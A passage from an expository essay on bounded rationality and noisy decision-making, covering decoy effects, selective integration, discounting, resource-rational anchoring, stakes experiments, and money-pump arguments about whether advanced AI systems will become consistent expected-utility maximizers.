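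In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the pattern still appears in this quarter if one uses the mean, and that the median summarizes the data poorly. Both sides can be right about the numbers. If most of the people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly and the rest erred mainly in one direction, the median would show no bias and the mean would show some.

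That result would fit Khaw and colleagues' account fairly well. They accept that people can solve a problem exactly once they recognize it as arithmetic, and 10 percent of $25 is easy to work out. But no calculation gives the value of a lottery to a particular person. The result would also fit a theory in which people have real preferences about risk and some of them mistook the mirrors for lotteries. The mirrors therefore can't establish how much of people's caution comes from noise.

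Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also objected that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce these particular errors. Noisy values offer one explanation. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, also denied that the paper rejects prospect theory, which has always been a description of behaviour. The dispute is over what the theory describes. *Noise and Bias* (2026) proposes that people sometimes maximize value imprecisely and sometimes use a simpler shortcut, and reports two experiments that support this. If that is right, noise alone won't explain all of these anomalies.

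### When a bad option is informative

A shopper undecided between two products may choose one after seeing a decoy, a third product that is clearly worse than the one chosen. An extra option can also change a choice between the others when learning about the options takes effort, as in Matějka and McKay's example, but a decoy can influence even an agent that doesn't choose what to learn.

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, give a simple argument for paying attention to a decoy. Options A, B and the decoy D have values drawn at random from the same distribution, and the agent knows only that B is better than D. Three orderings, from best to worst, are equally likely: B, A, D; B, D, A; and A, B, D. B beats A in two of them, so the agent should choose B. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, B is worth 67 on average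 and A is worth 50. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would average 58, so using the decoy gains the agent about 8.

Howes and colleagues then built an agent that estimates each gamble's average payoff with some noise, and also notes which gamble has the higher probability and which has the higher prize. It chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence. They ran this agent on 10 million randomly generated three-gamble problems at each level of noise. Perfect choices would have earned 75.69 on average, and random ones about 50. As the estimates became noisier, this agent's earnings fell more slowly than those of an agent that used only the estimates.

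The same agent reverses its choices when decoys change. In experiments by Douglas Wedell, people chose between gambles such as an 83 percent chance of $12 and a 67 percent chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. The decoy was sometimes a 78 percent chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize, and sometimes a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about 20 percent of matched pairs of choices, people each time chose the gamble that beat the decoy. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, the model matched Wedell's rates to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also correctly predicted that a decoy with a lower prize than either gamble would have no effect. Without noise in its estimates, the agent never reverses its choice.

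People gained almost nothing by reversing their choices in Wedell's experiment because the two main gambles were worth the same. The policy is useful where values vary and the decoy, D, is there by chance. If a seller added D because it makes B look good, D's presence would no longer be evidence that B is better than A.

The model does worse with "phantom" decoys, which are better than one of the options but unavailable. It predicts that seeing a phantom decoy will make people less likely to choose the option the decoy beats. One study of gambles found this effect, but in an experiment with 262 people choosing consumer products, only 27 consistently showed it, while 79 showed the opposite and 156 gave mixed results. People also differ in how they respond to ordinary decoys, and Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the options on each attribute explain part of this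 variation.

### Cycles that improve accuracy

The coffee drinker's cycle came from an inability to taste small differences. A cycle can also come from a method that makes choices more accurate. Suppose three flats have these scores:

| | Size | Light | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Flat C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each flat's scores add up to 6. If the agent compares two flats one feature at a time and ignores the lower score each time, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by 5 to 3. Psychologists call this selective integration, although in most versions the agent reduces the lower score rather than ignoring it.

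Ignoring the lower scores can help when noise arises late, while the agent is combining the scores rather than reading them. It tends to widen the difference between the totals, so the same amount of noise is less likely to reverse it. Suppose two options have many features, each scored at random between 0 and 100. Without noise, an agent that adds up all the scores is always right, and one that ignores the lower scores is right about 83 percent of the time. If late noise lowers the first agent's accuracy to 67 percent, the same noise lowers the second's to about 71 percent. The second agent does better whenever late noise lowers the first agent's accuracy below about 79 percent. This assumes that the agent can't magnify every score, which would protect it from late noise without discarding any scores.

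In 2016 Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues reported four experiments on this idea, in which people judged which of several streams of values was higher on average. In three of them, people gave less weight to whichever value was lower at each moment. The fourth used streams with equal averages arranged in a circle, like the flats, and people's choices violated transitivity. People with more late noise also relied more on selective integration, as expected if it protects against that noise.

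*Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* (Li, Herce Castañón et al., 2017) reports a similar benefit in a visual task. People judged the average tilt of a ring of striped patches and gave too little weight to the patches that differed most from the rest. Those who did this more were more accurate overall. In simulations, underweighting these outliers made an agent that combined the tilts perfectly less accurate, but it made an agent with late noise more accurate.

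*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) complicates the explanation. In its experiment, 112 people saw seven pairs of numbers, one pair at a time, and judged which side had the higher average. The numbers on each side stayed the same across conditions, but their pairing changed. People were most accurate when the numbers in each pair were close together, so they must have been comparing pairs instead of valuing each side separately. Some people's choices were best explained by distorted differences, as in selective integration, and other people's by larger differences being noisier. The best model combined both mechanisms. This noise makes choices less reliable, but it doesn't favour either side, so it wouldn't produce a cycle in an agent's most common choices.

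In *Perspectives on the mechanistic underpinnings of choice biases*, Tsetsos and Cao argue that researchers often can't identify the mechanism behind a bias from choices alone, since it may come from how the brain represents values, which information it samples or how it adds that information up. They propose tracking brain activity during the decision. The simulations show that a cycle can be part of the best method for a noisy agent, but researchers would need to tell these mechanisms apart to show that most human cycles arise this way.

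### Patience that looks like impatience

The same shrinkage can make a patient agent look impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that values rewards equally whenever they arrive but has to imagine how good future ones will be. Its forecasts are right on average, but their noise grows with the delay. If the agent expects a typical event to be worth zero and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay t, the fraction of a reward's true value that survives in its average estimate is

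1 ÷ (1 + at),

where a is the variance of the noise at a delay of one month divided by the variance of the true values, if t is in months. This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Suppose a is 0.2, and the agent can have a reward worth 100 in 12 months or one worth 115 in 13 months. It values them at 29 and 32 on average and plans to wait for the larger one. A year later, it sees the smaller reward clearly and values it at 100, but it values the larger one at only 96 on average, so it usually takes the smaller one.

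This looks like the broken plan to wait an extra day for a larger payment, except that Gabaix and Laibson's agent changes its choice after learning how good the nearer reward is, whereas that person had learned nothing new. A single utility function and set of probabilities can produce all the agent's choices, so it is consistent by the definition used here. It also has no reason to pay somebody to hold it to its plan, because its later choice will rest on better information. People who pay to lock their savings away must have some other reason, such as a lack of self-control.

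The explanation depends on how quickly forecasts become less reliable further into the future. If forecasts for next month were as unreliable as forecasts for next year, the agent would discount both by the same fraction. The model also predicts that better forecasters will seem more patient.

### Habits as simpler rules

An agent also has to store a policy, a rule that links each situation to an action. Suppose a clerk handles ten equally common kinds of form, nine of which belong in tray A and one in tray B. The labels are easy to read, but a rule that always picks the right tray must distinguish between the kinds, and it carries about 0.47 bits of information per form. Putting every form in tray A requires no such information and is right 90 percent of the time. If each bit used reduces the clerk's payoff by more than about 0.32 of the value of a correct choice, the clerk does best by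 always using tray A.

Bhui and colleagues define a policy's complexity as the amount of information that links situations to actions. The best tradeoff between reward and complexity follows the formula Matějka and McKay found for choices where information is penalized, with λ now the penalty on complexity. Under this formula, an action that is often right across situations becomes more likely in each of them. A clerk might put a form in tray A in one office but put the same form in tray B in an office where most forms belong in B, even though the form's correct tray is the same in both.

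Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, used this to explain perseveration, the tendency of people and other animals to repeat earlier choices regardless of how much reward those choices brought. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found the predicted bias in people, who simplified their policies across a set of tasks and favoured the actions they used most often. This bias differs from the inertia Steiner and colleagues described, which arises because the world may not have changed since the agent last checked. The clerk would keep using tray A even if the forms arrived in random order.

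## Which inconsistencies disappear when computation gets cheaper?

The clerk who puts every form in tray A would start using tray B if storing a more detailed rule took few enough resources. Other inconsistencies would remain however few resources computation took. To be consistent, an investor with thousands of interacting assets would need an algorithm that probably doesn't exist, and the coffee drinker would need different preferences. The table sorts inconsistencies by what would remove them.

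| What would remove it | Example | Effect of cheaper computation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | Giving two estimates of one quantity after starting from two anchors | The gap shrinks towards zero |
| An efficient algorithm that probably doesn't exist | Making many interacting decisions in a way that fits no utility function | It disappears from small problems but not from large ones |
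| Updated expectations after the environment changes | Reversing a choice because a seller planted a decoy | It fades only as the agent's values become nearly exact |
| Equal budgets for related questions | Judging a feminist bank teller more probable than a bank teller | It can survive a large increase if the budgets stay unequal |
| Different preferences | Preferring one lump to two, two to three, and three to one | None |

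Faster computers help little with large sets of interacting decisions. Each extra decision between two options doubles the number of combinations, so an agent that checks them all can handle only about ten more decisions on a computer a thousand times faster. With enough decisions, the agent therefore still faces Camara's trilemma between speed, consistency and guaranteed value.

An agent with outdated expectations can use a lot of computation on a problem that a little learning would solve. Take the agent that expects options to be worth 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and reads their values with noise of 10. If it moves to a place where the average is 160, it will estimate a typical option at 148. Halving the noise would raise that estimate to about 156. Changing the expected value to 160 would remove the bias without reducing the noise.

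Inconsistencies caused by unequal effort can also persist when an agent computes more. In the Linda example, drawing ten samples for "bank teller" but only four for "feminist bank teller" put the average answers in the wrong order. With ten times as many samples for each, the average answers are 5.9 and 6.2 percent, which are close to the true 5 and 4 percent but still in the wrong order. With four samples for each, they are 20 and 19.3 percent, which are much less accurate but in the right order.

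More thinking might save the coffee drinker a few pennies, but the drinker's tastes would still form a cycle. Similarly, the person who plans to wait for a larger payment and then takes the smaller one could foresee the change and lock the money away, but would still want the smaller payment.

### How much error is worth leaving

When thinking does reduce an error, a short calculation gives the amount that an optimal agent leaves. Suppose the agent starts with an error of d, each step of thinking multiplies the error by r, which is less than 1, and each step costs as much as c units of error. After t steps, the agent's total loss is

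d × rᵗ + c × t.

The loss is lowest where a little more thinking would save exactly what it costs. Setting the slope to zero gives

d × rᵗ × ln(1/r) = c.

The error at that point is d × rᵗ, so

error left = c ÷ ln(1/r).

With r at 0.8, a step cost of 0.1 leaves an error of about 0.45, and a step cost of 0.01 leaves about 0.045. The remaining error is proportional to the step cost and doesn't depend on the starting error d, because an agent that starts further away takes more steps and stops at the same distance. From a starting error of 10, the agent takes about 14 steps at the higher step cost and 24 at the lower one. If the step cost is above d × ln(1/r), which is 2.2 in this case, the agent does best to take no steps, and a small reduction in the step cost may not change its error.

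These numbers are only an illustration, because agents can take only whole steps, they rarely know r, and much of their thinking doesn't reduce errors at a constant rate. Lieder and colleagues derived the same expression as an upper limit on the bias in their sampling model of anchoring, where the rate is roughly constant.

Errors from random sampling fall more slowly. Suppose averaging N samples leaves a squared error of a ÷ N, and each sample adds a computation penalty of c. The sum of squared error and penalty is smallest when N = √(a ÷ c), which leaves a squared error of √(a × c). Reducing c a hundredfold therefore reduces the squared error only tenfold.

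Easier computation can even introduce an inconsistency before removing it. In Matějka and McKay's example, λ is the utility the agent gives up per unit of information. When λ is 1, adding option 3 to the menu makes the agent start choosing option 1 in state 2. When λ is 10, the agent learns nothing and never takes option 1, with or without option 3. When λ is 0.2, it takes option 1 in state 2 about 81 percent of the time without option 3 and almost always with it. When λ is 0, it always takes option 1 in that state, whichever menu it faces. The inconsistency therefore appears only at intermediate values of λ.

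### Shortcuts that extra thinking doesn't improve

The formula assumes that the agent works out each answer afresh, but people often reuse the answer to an earlier problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) includes habits among the behaviours that limited computation can explain, because habits let people skip computation-heavy planning when time is short.

Suppose a commuter once spent an hour comparing routes and has driven the best one ever since. Over 500 trips, that hour comes to about seven seconds per trip, so the comparison was worthwhile. If a new road later makes another route four minutes faster, ten extra minutes to think each morning won't help unless the commuter spends some of them comparing routes again. Recalling the usual route takes only a moment, and spending longer on it doesn't produce a better route. An ideal agent would compare again once the likely saving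 exceeded the effort, but the commuter couldn't tell that this had happened just from driving the usual route.

Shortcuts can also preserve inconsistencies. Someone who has learned to feel reassured by a 90 percent survival rate and alarmed by a 10 percent death rate could think about either figure for a long time without noticing the conflict. They would have to compare the two, and seeing one figure alone gives them no reason to.

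The 2023 paper *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* distinguishes the computation a procedure uses when it runs from the complexity of the procedure itself, and explains that most resource-rational models count only the first. When each step takes fewer resources, an agent can run its current procedure for longer, but it doesn't gain a better procedure. A child who learns to consider only a few options because of poor working memory may keep doing so after their memory improves. Likewise, a larger reasoning budget gives an AI model more steps but doesn't change what it learned in training.

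### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

In the formula, c is the penalty for a step of thinking divided by the penalty for an error. Making the penalty for an error a hundred times larger should therefore have the same effect as making the penalty for a step a hundred times smaller. Economists can raise the stakes of a decision, even though they can't make people think faster.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, did this with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions on one bias for a flat payment, then two on another bias with a chance of a bonus. The experimenters picked one of the last two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. Some sessions offered $1.30 and others, chosen at random, offered $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income of about $120. To keep preferences out of it, Enke and colleagues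 used only questions with an objectively correct answer:

- Base rates: 1 percent of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? The answer is 7.8 percent, but most people give a much higher figure. A second version used counts of women and a diagram.
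- Cards: four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Which must you turn over to check that every even number has green on the back? The answer is 8 and brown. A second version asked whom to check in a bar to enforce a minimum drinking age.
- Reflection: the bat-and-ball puzzle, and a similar one about nurses.
- Anchoring: does light take more or less than a certain number of minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and how many does it take? The last digit of the student's phone number determined whether the anchor was about 20 or about 80.

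Neglecting base rates is inconsistent as well as wrong, because no single probability assignment can include both the three given figures and the usual answer. The table shows results for every task except anchoring.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus, in percentage points | Extra time with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 47% |
| Base rates as counts | 25% | +7.5 | 52% |
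| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 30% |
| Cards about drinking age | 59% | +2.8 | 28% |
| Reflection | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |

Only the improvement on the reflection puzzles was statistically significant. Students worked harder for the larger bonus, spending 39 percent longer on each question on average, but most still got most of the questions wrong. The 68 researchers and Harvard students whom Enke and colleagues had asked for predictions expected larger gains. On average, they predicted that performance would rise by about 25 percent between no bonus and the small one, and by another 25 percent between the small bonus and the large one.

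Raising the bonus didn't reduce anchoring either. An anchor 10 points higher raised the average estimate by 4.9 points with the small bonus and 5.1 points with the large one, so about half of the anchor's influence remained in both cases. If students had been adjusting step by step and stopping at the best moment, a hundredfold rise in the stakes should have cut that influence from about half to about half a percent. That would have taken more than seven times as many steps, but the students spent only 24 percent longer. The results are compatible with a fall from 49 percent to about 35 percent, but not to anything near 0.5 percent. Enke and colleagues reject the resource-rational model of anchoring based on these results.

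Nobody used all the time available. One defence of the model is that students had little to gain by thinking longer, but even a small gain would have been worth far more than they usually earned in that time. Somebody with no idea how long light takes to reach Jupiter can only swap one guess for another, and the bonus required an answer within two minutes of the truth. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. With a 50 percent chance that the question counted, one percentage point of a $130 bonus is worth 65 cents, while the median student's income works out at about a cent per minute of full-time work.

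Perhaps the extra minute achieved nothing, and careful students are simply both slower and more accurate. In that case, the faster students were right to stop. If the extra minute did help, they stopped too soon, and their biases were at least partly mistakes. Neither explanation supports the idea that these biases would fade if thinking took less effort.

Students may also have stopped because they thought they were right. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 on both the card tasks and the reflection puzzles, where fewer than four answers in ten were correct. Someone who is wrongly certain sees no reason to think more, however little effort it takes. Enke and colleagues suggest that people need "the right way of looking at the problem" more than they need effort, which would be another remedy to add to the first table.

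In the bus experiments, by contrast, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted further from an anchor when they lost points for errors, although 100 points were worth only one cent. But those participants had seen ten past departure times, made five practice predictions and learned the correct answer after every round. They also lost points for each minute of error, so even a small improvement helped. The students in Nairobi had two questions, no feedback and a bonus for being almost exactly right. The resource-rational model may therefore be much more accurate for practised judgments than for unfamiliar puzzles, which would fit Howard's chess data.

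### Can any bias be made to look optimal?

A defender could still fit the model to the Nairobi results by assuming that each step removes hardly any of the error, or that thinking becomes harder when a month's income depends on it. This freedom to choose assumptions is the main objection to resource-rational explanations. Anyone who sees only the error can work backwards to a step cost that makes it optimal. If r is 0.8, for example, a leftover error of 5 is optimal when a step costs 1.1, and a leftover error of 50 is optimal when it costs 11.

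*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models agents that delegate their choices to a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. It similarly acknowledges that a modeller can easily make a particular machine the best choice by setting the right penalty for each state, and adds that experiments can presumably test whether the penalty is realistic.

Several of the 25 commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* raised this problem. In *The importance of constraints on constraints*, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) objected that the approach doesn't restrict what may count as a limit, so the limits used in one area of psychology often have nothing in common with those used in another. They wanted to state every limit as a limit on how much information the mind can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths answered that this would leave out limits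 on how much a person can do with information they already have.

Their broader reply was that they had never tried to prove people rational. They assume that people use their resources optimally because this narrows the search for the mechanisms behind a judgment. If the model predicts well, the assumption was useful, but that doesn't make it true. They also require independent evidence for any limit a model assumes, but agree that this evidence is hard to get because a poor result can come from a limit, a bad strategy or both.

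This defends the method well, but it gives up the stronger claim that a given bias is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths also point out that a policy can be the best one on average and still fail in unusual situations. That may explain the results for the students in Nairobi, who can't often have earned a month's income by solving a puzzle. It would also imply that people's biases persist in other rare, high-stakes decisions, such as buying a house.

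The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the central assumption can't be tested and argues that this does no harm. His *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026) suggests that psychologists build optimal models partly to see where people depart from them, because the departures can reveal limits that nobody knew about. A second paper, *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (2026), treats every agent as resource-rational by definition, because it counts anything that makes an agent perform worse as a limit. The only question left is which limits the agent has.

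Fleig-Goldstein argues that researchers should begin with the shortest list of cognitive limits. Suppose one theory holds that people combine evidence perfectly and another that they run out of memory on hard problems. If the first theory is wrong, a hard enough problem will eventually refute it, but no number of correct answers can refute the second, because people might still fail on the next, harder problem. Provided that researchers can arrange the possible lists in order, they will eventually reach the true theory and keep it if they start with the first theory and add a limit only when the data rule out their current theory.

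This may be a sound way to study the mind, but the definition of a limit is too broad for deciding which biases are optimal. One of Fleig-Goldstein's examples of a limit is drawing too few samples for the energy available. Most people would call that a mistake, and an agent that used the same energy better would not make it.

### Telling an optimal bias from a mistake

A bias is a plain mistake if the agent could have used a better procedure that took no more effort. To test for this, researchers need to set the penalty for thinking without using the bias they want to explain.

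They can do this by varying the stakes over several levels. A penalty on computation that fits the error at one level implies a particular error at every other level, so the data can contradict a model with only that number to adjust. Testing only whether the bias moves in the right direction is much weaker, since people who computed far too little at every level could still pass.

Another approach is to measure people's limits in a separate task. Researchers could interrupt people at set times to measure how quickly their errors shrink, and offer them other paid work to measure what their time is worth. These two measurements would predict when each person should stop if left alone, with no free parameters. Someone who regularly stopped earlier than predicted and earned less would be making a mistake, even if their errors shrank whenever the stakes rose.

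Caplin and Dean's two conditions can be tested without knowing how much effort thinking takes, but they don't detect people who consistently overestimate that effort.

Researchers can also teach people a better method and see whether they keep using it. If people become more accurate in the same time, their old method was not the best available to somebody who knew both. It might still have been reasonable before the lesson, because finding a method takes effort too, and a fair comparison would spread that effort over every use of the method. The card tasks suggest that the effort is sometimes small. With the small bonus, students solved the version about drinking age three times as often as the version about numbers and colours, which has the same logical structure, and took 106 seconds instead of 175. They already had a faster and more accurate way of thinking, but most of them didn't use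 it on the numbers and colours.

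## When can someone profit from an agent's inconsistency?

An agent can tolerate some inconsistencies when it meets problems by chance, but perhaps not when someone else chooses the problems. Exploitability is how much another party can gain by choosing offers or information to take advantage of an agent's inconsistencies. In the narrow sense, an agent is exploitable if someone can use a money pump on it, as happened to the coffee drinker who lost three pennies.

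An exploiter needs four things:

- It must know, or be able to guess, where the agent's choices conflict. A trader who doesn't know the drinker's tastes won't know which cup to offer next.
- It must control the offers or the information. A trader can't exploit somebody's preferences about a rare mineral without having some of the mineral to trade.
- It must gain more than it spends. If discovering the drinker's cycle takes $6 worth of effort, the trader needs 200 rounds at three pennies each to break even. If a million people shared the cycle, one round with each would bring in $30,000.
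- The target must not adapt. The drinker will probably notice something wrong long before the two-hundredth round.

### The argument that advanced agents will be consistent

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to remove their inconsistencies so that nobody can exploit them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy even if nobody else is involved. Other people can make the loss worse by looking for irrational choices to profit from. Economic competition and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality, but they act only on weaknesses that rivals already exploit. A self-improving AI could examine its own design and remove weaknesses that nobody had found yet. Omohundro argued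 that, in the limit, it would maximize expected utility.

Omohundro added that the AI would do this only if it didn't take too many resources, which is a large exception for an agent with limited computation. In the abstract of *The basic AI drives* (2008), he likewise predicts only that such systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses the prediction, adds that a theorem about who is exploitable doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational.

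Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent follows a dominated strategy if another available strategy would leave it better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. Yudkowsky argues that agents whose choices fit no utility function end up following such strategies. One example uses a version of the Allais paradox in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. A trader can exploit this with a switch that starts at A:

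1. The trader will soon toss a coin. On heads, the agent gets nothing. On tails, it gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if the switch is at B.
2. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 percent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 percent chance of $5 million. The agent pays a penny to move the switch to B.
3. If the coin lands tails, the agent is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million. It pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

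The agent has lost one penny if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails, and would have done better to leave the switch alone. If it had foreseen the second payment, it could have refused the first.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But if people can't find a powerful AI's inconsistencies, it may make sense for them to treat it as consistent. This argument applies only to observers who are less capable than the AI. Another AI with similar computing power might find inconsistencies that people miss, so a system that looks consistent to its designers could still lose money to a rival.

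### Do preferences have to be complete?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the argument. Savage's theorem, for example, connects the axioms with expected utility but isn't about dominated strategies. Yudkowsky had suggested that the real argument for expected utility was the complete class theorem, which shows, roughly, that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. However, this theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

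Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and still has none if somebody adds a dollar to the egg. The agent isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, and a trader may be able to exploit it. The agent might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. It would end up a dollar poorer, even though it had no objection to either swap.

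Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one.

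Yudkowsky replied that a trader could swap two goods in whichever direction helped complete a pump, since an agent with no preference between them wouldn't object. With the usual pump against cycles, this would extend the complete class theorem to agents that started with gaps. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would refuse the harmful swap, so the pump doesn't force it to fill its gaps, and the theorem still doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky compared such agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoids domination without looking like an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley described an agent that can be as powerful as you like but has a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album.

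Thornley is right that the theorems don't imply that an agent must have complete preferences. But he agreed that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He was mainly disputing the idea that a powerful agent that doesn't start out as one will probably become one later.

An agent with limited computation would find the rule harder to follow, because it would have to remember the options it had turned down and compare new offers with them. It would also need to know which options it would face later. If the album unexpectedly burned and the agent could then have either the egg alone or nothing, the rule would forbid both, because the agent likes each less than the egg with the dollar. Incomplete preferences alone therefore don't make an agent exploitable, but the agent needs memory and foresight to avoid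 exploitation.

### Is immunity worth having?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to predict how an AI will behave. Of the theorem's other axioms, he objects to continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump. Suppose an agent refuses to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, to get something slightly better. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, just as it would to remove a 10 percent risk. This may be unwise, but the penny buys some safety, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss.

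Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every money pump that does exist. One reason is that immunity to money pumps has limited value. It helps only if somebody knows about the inconsistency, wants to exploit it and is able to. It also doesn't protect against other methods of exploitation, which can work even on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Fraudsters give people false information, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and governments make threats.

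Immunity to exploitation also takes resources that an agent or its designers could use for something else. Instead of making an AI's preferences consistent, designers might do more good by improving its understanding of financial markets, which would protect it from better-informed traders. Full consistency may also take too much computation, as Camara's theorems suggest, though an agent could approximate it.

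Bales describes a further problem for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to trade C for A, and the first AI would consider that paying for something worse. The first AI may therefore have a reason to keep the cycle in its successor's preferences.

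Some successful institutions have cycles too. On a board of three, majority voting can favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even though each member's own preferences are transitive. Companies in very competitive markets still use majority voting, and Bales takes this as tentative evidence that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. But whoever controls the order of the votes can exploit the cycle. A chair who wants X can hold the vote between Y and Z first, then put the winner, Y, against X. The harm therefore depends on who sets the agenda, and outsiders usually can't set it.

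Bales concludes that AI systems will face pressure to approximate agents that nobody can exploit, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021) also describes this pressure as a force in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This weaker conclusion fits agents with limited computation better than a prediction of full consistency, because they must choose which weaknesses are worth fixing. But Bales notes that an adversary could target any exploitable preference, even one that rarely matters otherwise. Access to an AI's source code might make such preferences easier to find.

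### How much could a trader take from ordinary shoppers?

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures inconsistency by the amount of money a trader could extract. Suppose a household buys 4 loaves of bread and 2 bags of rice when bread costs $2 and rice costs $1. Later the prices are reversed, and it buys 2 loaves and 4 bags. It spends $10 each time, even though the other basket would have cost $8, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other.

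A trader who could buy at both sets of prices would get each basket for $8, when it was cheap, and sell it to the household for $10. The profit is $4 on $20 of spending, so the money pump index is 20 percent. For a longer cycle, the index is the total amount the household could have saved by buying the next basket in the cycle each time, divided by its total spending.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 American households from two years of supermarket food purchases, grouped into four-week periods. Of these households, 396 had at least one inconsistency. The typical index was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on an average month's food spending of $213. The median number of inconsistencies was only two, out of 325 possible pairs of periods. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have a higher index.

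Even these small amounts may overstate the inconsistency, because the data gave shelf prices and some shoppers paid less by using coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of this size could explain all the violations, though their test tends to miss real inconsistencies. In simulations where households divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom, so the violations are not simply a sign of careless shopping.

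A trader can sometimes profit from an agent whose choices are consistent. For example, a household might buy more bread at a higher price after a pay rise, and a trader who could buy at the old price and sell at the new one would profit. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two definitions of utility maximization, and explains when the amount extracted is a useful measure.

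Finding the pumps also takes computation. With 26 periods, there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median money pump indices are computationally hard to calculate. This is a bigger problem for economists than for traders, who need only one profitable cycle. Checking pairs of purchases was enough to find all but one of the inconsistent households.

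Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character. A real trader would have to predict the household's choices and trade at both sets of prices, and would rarely find an opportunity. But the supermarkets hadn't set their prices to create cycles in any particular household's choices, so the index doesn't measure how much someone could gain by setting prices that do.

### When an adversary chooses the problem

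An adversary can defeat a program that is best on average by making a rare situation common. Suppose a program gains 1 point in most environments and loses 100 in one that comes up once in a thousand times. It averages about 0.9 points and may well be the best program available. If an adversary can create the bad environment every time, the program loses 100 points every time. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality doesn't rule out this loss, because it uses the probabilities that the designer expected the environments to have.

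The same problem affects how long an agent thinks. The earlier agent usually starts with an error of 10. Each step cuts the error by 20 percent but adds a penalty equal to 0.1 units of error, so the agent does best with 14 steps. If it fixes its budget at 14, an adversary can give it a much worse starting point, such as an extremely misleading number. The table is an illustration and doesn't show measurements of a real agent.

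| Situation | Steps | Error left | Cost of thinking | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual error of 10 | 14 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Planted error of 1,000, fixed budget | 14 | 44 | 1.4 | 45.4 |
| Planted error of 1,000, adjusted budget | 35 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

If the agent notices the problem and takes 35 steps, it removes almost all the error but does two and a half times as much computation. An adversary can therefore burden an agent with extra computation even when it fails to mislead the agent.

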